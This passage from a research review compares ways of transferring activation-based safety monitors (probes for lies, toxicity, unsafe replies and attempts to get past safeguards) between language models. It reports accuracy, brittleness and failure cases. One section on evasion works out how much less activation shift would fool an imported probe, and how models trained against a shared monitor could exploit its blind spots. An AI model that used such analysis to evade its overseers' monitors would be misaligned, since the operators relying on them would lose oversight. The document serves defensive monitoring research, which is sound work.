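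The trivia results don't show that the transferred probes could find the truth when a model was lying. The models chose the right option on 95.8% of two-option questions from the SciQ collection, 87.4% from MMLU and 68.8% from TruthfulQA, so a probe that only read the model's own choice would predict the correct option with an AUROC of about 0.96, 0.87 and 0.69. The transferred probes reached 0.993, 0.962 and 0.731, but the difference could come from how confident the model was.

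Detecting unsafe replies is the task closest to what a real monitor does, and here recall fell more than AUROC. At a 10% false-alarm rate, recall fell from 82% to 63.5% on BeaverTails prompts and from 66% to 53% on Toxic-chat prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, recall would be even lower.

Each source model supplied only 600 labelled replies for these safety probes. On BeaverTails, 2 to 12% of the replies were unsafe, so a probe had about 12 to 73 positive examples. In a separate trivia test, using ten times as many questions raised the average AUROC on other models only from 0.758 to 0.765. The mismatch between models apparently limited these probes more than sample size did.

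A probe fitted on a small model can also work on a much larger one. On MMLU questions, a probe fitted on Llama-3.2-1B had an AUROC of 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. A probe fitted on the larger model itself reached 0.960. Developers might therefore do some of their labelling on a smaller model that is cheaper to run, although probes don't always transfer this well.

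Another test gives more direct evidence that models arrange texts in similar patterns. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match two models' anchors using only the distances among them. They matched 20.7% of 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used these partly wrong matches had an AUROC of 0.790, close to the 0.832 they reached with the correct matches.

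### Adapters to a shared space

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) learn a translation from each model's activations into a shared 3,072-dimensional space, and fit monitors there. They need activations for the same text from every model, but models divide text into tokens differently, so they use only passages that end at a token boundary in all the source models. They take the last token's activation from halfway through each network.

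The first step is normalisation, which removes differences in scale:

*N*(*h*) = *W*(*h* − *m*)/*s*

Here *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of each coordinate, and the matrix *W* reduces the correlations between coordinates. Each model has its own two matrices, called an adapter pair. The first converts normalised activations to 3,072 numbers, which a small network shared by all the models turns into the shared representation *z*. The second matrix and another shared network convert *z* back into the model's activations.

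Kim and colleagues trained these parts on four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using 1.42 million matched positions. Training rewarded three results:

- A model's activation survives the trip into the shared space and back.
- An activation from one model, converted through the shared space, resembles another model's activation for the same text.
- Representations of the same text lie closer together than representations of different texts.

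They then froze everything. A new model joins by training only its own adapter pair to minimise

loss = error in rebuilding the model's own activation + |*z*_new − *z̄*|²

where *z̄* is the average representation of the same text in the four original models. The original models' representations can't change, so neither can the scores of any monitor fitted to them.

To measure how much text is needed to add a new model, the researchers took one model's representation of a passage and found the closest match among another model's representations of 3,600 passages. When OLMo-2-7B was added using 3,000 positions, the closest match was the same passage 88 to 90% of the time. With 10,000 positions this rose to 99.6%, and more text made no real difference. At about 12 positions per document, 10,000 positions come from only about 830 documents, although the normalization step uses averages from about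 200,000 activations.

Kim and colleagues tested monitors using 100,000 positions. They fitted nine probes to the four original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo, where the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.959. On the original models, the probes averaged 0.966, about the same as probes fitted to each model separately.

Some of these nine tasks were very easy. In the toxicity task, for example, the toxic texts were online comments and the others were news stories, so a probe could succeed by recognising the genre. The average on OLMo was 0.994 for the four tasks that took the two kinds of text from different collections, and 0.931 for the other five, which included harmful requests, sentiment and bias.

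All nine probes also classified texts written by people or other programs, and none was used to detect misconduct by OLMo itself. OLMo had already passed a compatibility test that five of nine candidate models failed.

### The affine theorem

In Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, there is a proof that, in one idealised case, an exact translation between two models must exist. Let *h*(*x*) and *h′*(*x*) be the two models' final-layer states for a text *x*, each with *d* numbers. Each model multiplies its state by a matrix, *U* or *U′*, to get a score for every possible next token. The theorem assumes that

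- the models give identical scores, so that *U′h′*(*x*) = *Uh*(*x*) for every text,
- the states *h*(*x*) span all *d* dimensions, and
- both matrices have rank *d*, so no direction in the state disappears when the model calculates its scores.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix *M* for which *h′*(*x*) = *Mh*(*x*) for every text. The argument is short. Because *U′* has rank *d*, some matrix *L* undoes it, so that *LU′* is the identity. Multiplying both sides of the first assumption by *L* gives *h′*(*x*) = *LUh*(*x*), so *M* = *LU*. Substituting this back gives *U′M* = *U*, and *U* couldn't have rank *d* if *M* lost a dimension. If the output layers also add a constant to each score, the relation becomes

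*h′*(*x*) = *Mh*(*x*) + *b*

which is an invertible affine map.

For example, suppose *M* turns every state (*p*, *q*) in the first model into (2*p*, *p* + *q*) in the second, so (2, 1) becomes (4, 3). A probe with weights (2, −1) scores (2, 1) as 3 but (4, 3) as 5. Converting the weights with the inverse of *M* gives (1.5, −1), and the probe then scores (4, 3) as 3.

Real models don't give identical scores, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which similar outputs imply similar states. The possible error is large if changing the state in some directions barely changes the output. A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns the final layer, while most monitors use earlier ones. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may follow different rules. The theorem makes it plausible that a linear translation can work, but doesn't guarantee one at the layer a monitor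 uses.

The theorem also does not guarantee that anchors will work. Anchors need the angles between texts to match in the two models, which is more than the theorem establishes, because an affine map can change angles. In the example, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90° apart in the first model, but their counterparts in the second are 63° apart. Adapters can correct this stretching because they learn the conversion from data.

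A second theorem in the same paper limits which probes can be converted this way. If a simple family of probes gives the same possible scores after any affine change of coordinates, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes and full quadratic probes meet this condition. Probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates don't, because one coordinate in the first model usually becomes a mixture of many in the second.

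### Only some directions need aligning

Because changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its score, a translation can get those directions wrong. Lee and Kondor use this to simplify the translation. If the rows of a matrix *P* are the weights of *k* probes, a change *v* in the activation leaves every score the same when

*Pv* = 0

With *k* probes, at most *k* directions affect any score, and these are called probe-visible. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 numbers, so with 11 probes at least 3,573 directions have no effect on any score.

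The probes are moved from Qwen to Mistral-7B by running unlabelled texts through both models and using ridge regression to predict the 11 visible coordinates of each Qwen activation from Mistral's activations. The original probes are then applied to the predictions. The regression matrix has about 45,000 entries, compared with 14.7 million for predicting the whole Qwen activation.

The probes shouldn't be too similar, and a varied set is more useful here than a large one. If one probe has weights (1, 0) and another has (1, 0.1), their scores differ by only a tenth of the second coordinate. Recovering that coordinate means multiplying the difference by ten, which also multiplies any error in the difference by ten.

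Without any labels from Mistral, the transferred probes had the following AUROC:

| Property | On Qwen2.5-7B | On Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | 0.974 | 0.669 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new probes fitted to 500 labelled examples from the target model, and adding 25 such labels rarely improved the transferred probes. This is the strongest argument for reusing a monitor from another model when a developer has only a small sample, though the benefit clearly depends on the property being monitored.

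The transferred probes also worked on replies. Lee and Kondor had Mistral write eight replies to each prompt and used the probes to choose one. The share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, while the model refused 5% of harmless requests.

Translating only the visible directions makes the original probes no more accurate than translating the whole activation. Both methods gave the same AUROC for toxicity and sentiment, because the regression fits each coordinate separately. They differed on properties that none of the original probes covered. A probe for privacy violations, with only 1.4% of its direction among the visible ones, reached an AUROC of 0.677 on Mistral with the visible directions alone and 0.929 with the whole activation.

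Lee and Kondor see the lower figure as an advantage because it shows the developer that the original probes don't cover privacy. But the higher figure shows that the full translation preserved the information. A developer who wants to detect privacy violations could use the full translation or add a privacy probe before fitting the small translation.

### Averaging a direction over several models

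*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) combines anchors with directions from several models, using 300 anchors and one layer per model. In each model, Kim and Han subtract the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation, scale the results to length 1, and stack them as the rows of a matrix *B*. They center and scale a text's activation in the same way to get a vector *u*, and the text's anchor coordinates are *Bu*.

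In each source model, the direction for a property is the difference between the average activations of positive and negative examples. They convert these directions to anchor coordinates and average them into one direction *c*. The score of a text in a new model is

(*Bu*)·*c* = *u*·(*Bᵀc*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights *Bᵀc*. *B* comes from the anchors, which need no labels, and *c* comes from the source models. The weights can only be a combination of the anchors' directions, which span at most 299 of 4,096 dimensions after centering. If that span misses the direction that marks a lie, no probe built from the anchors can use it.

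Each of five models served in turn as the new one. Probes fitted to the other models' anchor coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.95 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.74 on Gemma. Accuracy was nearly the same with two source models or with 75 anchors. As in the adapter study, some of the ten tasks paired texts from different collections and were probably easy.

Averaging can cancel errors specific to one source model, but it can't correct a fault in the sample they all share. Kim and Han used the same 100 pairs of texts for each property in every source model. Kim and colleagues trained each probe on 800 examples, which came from only 200 different texts. If all the harmful texts in such a sample ended in a full stop, every source model would introduce the same error.

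### What each method needs from a new model

| Method | Labels from the new model | Text that the new model has to process | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke probe | Yes | Labelled examples | Fit a new probe |
| Anchored probe, Bakker and Louizos | No | 300 or 600 anchors | None |
| Averaged direction, Kim and Han | No, except perhaps to choose a layer | 300 anchors | None |
| Visible directions, Lee and Kondor | No | Texts that the source model has also processed | One regression |
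| Adapter pair, Kim and colleagues | No | 10,000 to 100,000 positions shared with the source models | 3,000 training steps |

Kim and Han are an exception because they picked each model's layer by how well its directions agreed with those of the other models. Finding those directions appears to require labelled examples from every model, including the new one. Agreement varied little across the middle layers, so a developer could probably use a fixed depth instead.

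The methods can't be ranked by their AUROC figures, because each study used different models and tasks. Bakker and Louizos set the hardest test in one respect, because their safety labels depended on what each model wrote. Anchored probes are also the easiest to set up, which makes them the natural choice for a developer with one monitor to move. Adapters take more work to set up, but then work with any number of monitors and with other tools that read activations.

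The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The averaged direction and the visible-direction method both reduce to one list of weights on the new model, so they need about as much as an ordinary probe. Bakker and Louizos's method can't be reduced this way because it uses an arccosine. With 600 anchors and 131,072 numbers per vector, it needs about 79 million multiplications for each token of a reply. By the figures in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, that is hundreds of times the computation of a simple monitor on every layer, but only about 2% of that of a small checking model.

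None of the methods provides an alarm threshold for the new model. A developer can set one using harmless examples from that model, but measuring recall requires real cases of the misconduct. The developer reused a monitor from another model to avoid finding such cases.

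## Whether shared monitors are more brittle than monitors built for one model

A developer who reuses a monitor from other models needs fewer labels, but the monitor may break more easily than one built for the developer's own model. Its accuracy could fall when the developer updates the model or when users submit a new kind of text. It could also fail on a particular model from the start, or the model could evade it. Researchers have measured how well shared monitors work after changes and on unfamiliar models, but they have hardly studied evasion.

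### Updates to the monitored model

Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's study of model updates, this time including anchored probes. They fitted probes to 315 prompts from XSTest. They froze the probes, then either quantized two Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests. AUROC changed by these amounts:

| Model and update | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
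|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, quantized | −0.023 to −0.036 | −0.023 to −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
| 7B, quantized | −0.002 to −0.003 | −0.002 to −0.004 | −0.001 to +0.001 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe lost the least performance in every fine-tuning test, but this may be because it combines six layers, not because it is anchored. On the 7B model, one-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary ones, and the comparison did not include an ordinary probe on the same six layers.

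On the 3B model, part of the six-layer probe's advantage over the one-layer anchored probes comes from the AUROC scale. After one fine-tuning test, the six-layer probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to about 0.960, and the one-layer probes' fell from 0.938 to about 0.870. If the scores follow normal curves, each lost a little over a quarter of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. On the 7B model, the same test reduced the six-layer probe's separation by about 6% and the one-layer probes' by almost half, so the advantage there is real.

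The argument that a rotation preserves angles doesn't explain this result either, because it applies only if the developer recomputes the anchors' activations after the update. Bakker and Louizos used the old activations for the results in the table. When they recomputed them, the six-layer probe did about as well in some tests and worse in others, with a drop of up to 0.065 on the 3B model.

With the old anchors in place, an anchored probe is close to an ordinary one. If it used the cosine of each angle, its score would depend on

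Σ *wᵢ* cos *θᵢ* = (*g*/|*g*|)·(Σ *wᵢaᵢ*/|*aᵢ*|)

where *g* is the text's activation, *aᵢ* is the stored activation of anchor *i*, and *wᵢ* is that anchor's weight. The right-hand side is a linear probe on the activation after scaling it to length 1. Bakker and Louizos tried this version too. It lost 0.063 to 0.077 on the 3B model and 0.005 to 0.024 on the 7B model, still less than the ordinary probes lost.

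These tests are only weak evidence about shared monitors, because the researchers fitted each probe to the same model they later updated. A monitor fitted to a different model might be more or less stable.

### New kinds of text and shorter prompts

Bakker and Louizos did test imported probes on new kinds of text. They fitted probes on one dataset and applied them to a related one, either on the same model or on a different one. They chose the source of each imported probe as in their main tests. The AUROC on the new dataset was:

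| Change of text | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH to GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems | 0.630 | 0.753 | 0.705 |
| Between trivia collections, average | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, unsafe replies | 0.727 | 0.702 | 0.651 |
| Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, unsafe replies | 0.839 | 0.855 | 0.796 |

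In mathematics and trivia, a probe imported from another model did better than the model's own ordinary probe. At a 10% false-alarm rate on GSM8K, the imported probe detected 31% of correct solutions and the ordinary one 18%. For unsafe replies, the task closest to real monitoring, the imported probes did worse in both directions. The model's own anchored probe beat the imported one in every comparison, so sharing worsened detection even where the anchored design helped.

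A change of prompt affected imported probes much less than the others. Bakker and Louizos removed the trivia prompt's instruction to answer with a single letter. Ordinary probes' scores then fell by an average of 0.111 from 0.934, and those of the models' own anchored probes fell by 0.081. The imported probes' scores started lower, at 0.896, but changed by only 0.011, so they ended up higher.

One possible explanation is that the best probe for a single model relies partly on features specific to that model and prompt. A probe that also works on other models can't rely on them as much. Choosing the source probe by its results on several models would strengthen this effect. Bakker and Louizos treat the idea as tentative, since they tested only one family of prompt changes.

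### Models on which an imported probe fails

The clearest failure was on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A probe fitted on other models predicted whether GPT-OSS would solve a mathematics problem with an AUROC of only 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. An anchored probe fitted to 2,000 of GPT-OSS's own solutions reached 0.787, so the model's activations did contain relevant information. GPT-OSS was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks, but other differences could also explain the failure.

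The same model caused no such trouble in trivia, where imported probes averaged 0.944. Results for three models from outside the original group varied by task:

| New model | Unsafe replies, own probe | Unsafe replies, imported | True answers, own probe | True answers, imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.896 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 0.807 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.869 | 0.726 | 0.924 | 0.865 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.731 | 0.669 | 0.930 | 0.856 |

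The unsafe replies in this table are to prompts from Toxic-chat, and the true answers are to two-option TruthfulQA questions. The gaps looked larger on BeaverTails, but these models wrote very few unsafe replies to its prompts. For GPT-OSS, only 1.5% of replies were unsafe, which is three in a test set of 200 and too few for a useful estimate.

Imported probes also did badly on weak models. Llama-3.2-3B chose the right TruthfulQA option only 55.8% of the time, and probes imported from five other models had an average AUROC of 0.464 on it. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, a model's accuracy and the success of imported probes had a rank correlation of 0.976. In the Llama family, probes from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models had an AUROC of about 0.51 on the 1-billion-parameter model, whose own probe reached 0.682.

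This pattern favours a developer who moves a monitor from an older model to a more capable one. But we would also expect it if imported trivia probes mostly detected the option the model prefers, which would make them poor lie detectors.

How well a probe transfers also depends on which model it was trained on. On unsafe replies, probes from Qwen2.5-7B averaged an AUROC of 0.876 on other models, while those from Mistral-7B averaged 0.664. On BeaverTails, a probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral reached 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama reached only 0.429. Probes transferred slightly better between models of the same family than between unrelated models, at 0.849 against 0.808, and similar size made no difference.

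AUROC can understate the loss in performance on trivia, as it can on unsafe replies. The imported probes had an AUROC of 0.731 on TruthfulQA, but their recall was only 34% at a 10% false-alarm rate.

More complex monitors can fail on a new model simply because the average and spread of their inputs change. When Bakker and Louizos replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, its average AUROC on other models fell to 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. The network had been trained on angles with the source model's average and spread. Using the average and spread of the new model's own anchors instead raised the figures to 0.765 and 0.780, without any labels. The same correction changed the AUROC of linear probes by at most about 0.01.

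### Checks before deployment

Before connecting models to a shared space through adapters, Kim and colleagues screened out incompatible ones. They fitted a linear map between each candidate's activations and those of Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 matched positions, then used the mapped activations to search for the matching text among 4,096 others. They found the match at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates and at most 4.7% of the time for five. Using Qwen as the reference model produced the same two groups.

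The screen needs no labels, but it can reject models that would work with a particular monitor. Mistral-7B failed it with a score of 2.6%, yet a toxicity probe that Lee and Kondor transferred to Mistral reached an AUROC of 0.926. Both results can hold because the screen tests a map of the whole activation, while a single monitor needs only the directions it uses.

Passing the screen does not guarantee that every monitor will work, either. OLMo-2-7B passed, and eight of nine shared probes did about as well on it as on the source models. The ninth, for social bias, had an AUROC of 0.853 on OLMo and 0.956 to 0.988 on the source models. Kim and colleagues did not fit a bias probe to OLMo itself, so the lower score could be due to the transfer or to the way OLMo represents bias.

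They found a more severe failure with a tool that another team had built to describe Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. A classifier that read its descriptions of OLMo's activations recognised 86 to 100% of texts for eight properties but only 6% for sentiment, a failure that an average over many properties can hide. A direct probe on the shared representation detected sentiment in OLMo with an AUROC of 0.968, so the information was probably lost in the step from the shared representation to the tool.

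Bakker and Louizos looked for similar warning signs in the anchors. When they moved probes from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat, the probes lost more accuracy than when they moved them the other way, and the new texts lay slightly farther from their nearest anchors. Across all their tests, however, this distance was only moderately related to the loss. They also compared the distances among the anchors in one model with those in the other, but the rank correlation between this similarity and successful transfer was at most 0.27.

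Drawing anchors from both datasets raised recall on Toxic-chat from 25% to 36% at a 10% false-alarm rate. But it lowered the average AUROC over the two directions from 0.750 to 0.704, so it isn't a general remedy.

Lee and Kondor's method translates only the directions that a set of existing probes uses. For a more exact check, they calculate how much of a new probe's direction lies within the span of those directions. In an artificial test, a property inside the span transferred with 99% accuracy and one outside it with 52%, about the same as guessing. Translating the whole activation gave 99% for both.

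The check is less reliable on real data. Lee and Kondor examined 21 properties, looking for those that had less than 5% of their direction inside the span but still had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three new models when they translated the whole activation. Five properties met both criteria with the largest set of probes, and eight did with the smallest. Lee and Kondor call these "silent failures" because the monitors worked as measured by AUROC, even though nothing in the span supports relying on them.

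A monitor can also fail when the translation fully covers its probe's direction. The probe for attempts to get past safeguards was in the original set, so its direction lay entirely inside the span, but its AUROC on Mistral was only 0.669. The coverage check can't establish that a direction means the same thing in another model.

A small labelled sample from the new model is therefore useful even if it is too small to fit a good monitor. With 30 positive and 30 negative examples, a monitor that scores examples at random would get an AUROC between about 0.35 and 0.65 in 19 tests out of 20. A developer could use such a sample to catch a failure like the one on GPT-OSS, but not to choose between two monitors that both work fairly well.

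### What sharing may do to evasion

No published study appears to have compared a shared monitor with a custom one on the same model under the same pressure to evade, though the search was limited. The arguments below are inferences from geometry and from tests of other monitors.

A less accurate monitor has a smaller margin. On BeaverTails, a model's own ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.965, which corresponds to a margin of 1.28 in the earlier two-cluster model of activations. The imported probe had an AUROC of 0.864, which corresponds to a margin of 0.78. Evading the imported probe by shifting activations directly against its weights would therefore take about 39% less movement. On Toxic-chat, it would take about 19% less.

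Those ordinary probes had 600 labelled replies from the monitored model. With fewer labels, a bespoke probe would lose its advantage over an imported one. If |*μ*| = 3 and activations have 4,096 coordinates, as before, a bespoke probe needs about 33 labelled examples to reach an AUROC of 0.864. It needs about 60 to match the toxicity probe that Lee and Kondor moved to Mistral, but only five to match their probe for detecting attempts to get past safeguards. Real bespoke probes may need fewer examples, since the simple model tends to overestimate the number. An imported monitor is therefore most attractive when labels are very scarce and the property transfers well.

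A numerical example illustrates the earlier comparison with monoculture. Suppose an operator runs five models, and the chance that someone finds a way past any given monitor is 10%. If each model has its own monitor and the monitors fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 41%, but the chance that all five fail is only 0.001%. A shared monitor fails for all five models or for none, so the chance of total failure is 10%, even though the expected number of failures is the same.

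Both assumptions are probably too simple. A shared monitor is a more valuable target, so its chance of failure may be above 10%. Bespoke monitors aren't independent if developers fit them to the same texts. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) links the spread of attacks between computer vision systems to sensitivities their defences share. By contrast, Aremu and colleagues found that few prompts prepared against one model and secret key got past a monitor with another key on a different model. Those monitors were designed to differ, whereas a shared monitor uses the same decision rule everywhere.

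A shared monitor may miss the same kind of misconduct on every model, and several models trained against it could each learn to exploit that gap. Each would have to learn this separately, because when one model learns to shift its activations, the change is in its own weights and does not spread to the others.

Some shared designs also limit what a developer can recover by refitting. OLMo's adapter linearly converts activations of 4,096 numbers to 3,072, so at least 1,024 independent directions have no effect on the shared representation. No monitor fitted in the shared space can use a signal that lies entirely in those directions. When Kim and colleagues converted activations to the shared space and back, the conversion preserved 73% of the variation for OLMo and 59% for Qwen3-14B, the largest model they connected.

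Anchors further limit what a shared monitor can detect, because a few hundred of them span only a small part of the activation space. An ordinary linear probe also ignores almost every direction, but a developer can search all of them when refitting it. If a shared monitor's scores fall and evasion is possible, the developer should refit on the model's full activations before concluding that the signal is gone.

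### A shared monitor as a second opinion

A shared monitor may be more useful alongside a monitor built for one model than as a replacement for it. It can serve as a held-out monitor without using up the target model's scarce labels, because its labels come from other models. It also remains available after training has made misconduct rare.

How much it adds depends on how different the two monitors are. Suppose both have the same margin *m*, and *c* is the cosine of the angle between their weights on the monitored model. The shortest shift that brings a typical harmful conversation down to both thresholds has length

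*m* × √(2/(1 + *c*))

If the two monitors' weights point the same way, their cosine *c* is 1 and the second monitor adds nothing. The shift must be 26% longer than for one monitor if the cosine is 0.25, and 41% longer if the weights are at right angles. The second monitor therefore helps only modestly against someone who knows both. It helps more if the developer trains against only the bespoke monitor and holds out the imported one.

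Two monitors also produce more false alarms than one. If either can raise an alarm, the developer can keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 1% by limiting each monitor to 0.5%, but this reduces each monitor's recall. Sometimes it may be better to use the imported monitor only for audits, and to investigate if it increasingly disagrees with the bespoke monitor.

Pooling data from more models does not necessarily improve a shared monitor much. When Kim and colleagues pooled activations from four models, their probes hardly improved, probably because all four models had processed the same 200 texts. Labeled examples of new kinds of misconduct would probably help more than activations from a fifth model.

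For some properties, a developer can add a second check without moving the monitor to another model. Toxicity is visible in the text, so the developer could run each reply through the source model and apply the probe there. This would give the same protection as a frozen copy, but it would not work well for lies, which depend on what the monitored model believes.

### A test that would settle the question

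A fair comparison has to separate three causes of missed cases: low accuracy from the start, ordinary drift and evasion. Researchers could run it as follows:

1. They choose a task in which a separate judge can tell whether misconduct occurred, such as answering questions about supplied facts. The shared monitor must not have used any labels from the model they will train.
2. They fit bespoke monitors to 30, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples from that model and import monitors from several others. All the monitors use the same number of layers and the same type of probe, with thresholds set on the same harmless examples from the new model.
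3. They pair each imported monitor with the bespoke monitor closest to it in recall, so that neither has a head start.
4. They train copies of the model with no monitor, against the bespoke monitor and against the imported one, using the same penalty and several random seeds.
5. They apply every monitor, with its original threshold, to confirmed misconduct by every copy.

For each monitor they would then calculate

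loss from pressure = recall on the unmonitored copy − recall on the copy trained against the monitor

Suppose both monitors start with a recall of 70%, and each catches 65% of misconduct by the unmonitored copy. On the copies trained against them, the bespoke monitor catches 50% and the imported monitor catches 35%. Training pressure has then reduced recall by 15 points for the bespoke monitor and 30 for the imported one, so the imported monitor would be more brittle on this task. With recall near 60%, each estimate from 200 confirmed cases has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a ten-point difference between two copies would be only just distinguishable from chance. The variation between training runs could be larger than this sampling error, so the experiment needs several seeds.

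The same copies would show whether adding a second monitor helps. If training against the bespoke monitor lowers the imported monitor's recall almost as much as the bespoke monitor's, the two have similar weaknesses and the developer gains little by running both.

To test for a common weakness, the researchers would repeat the training on several models that share a monitor and compare the misconduct it misses in each. If these models learn the same kinds of undetected misconduct more often than models trained against separate bespoke monitors do, sharing the monitor has let many models exploit the same gap. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a different set of 300 anchors or a different source model, since one unlucky choice could make either kind of monitor look worse than it is.
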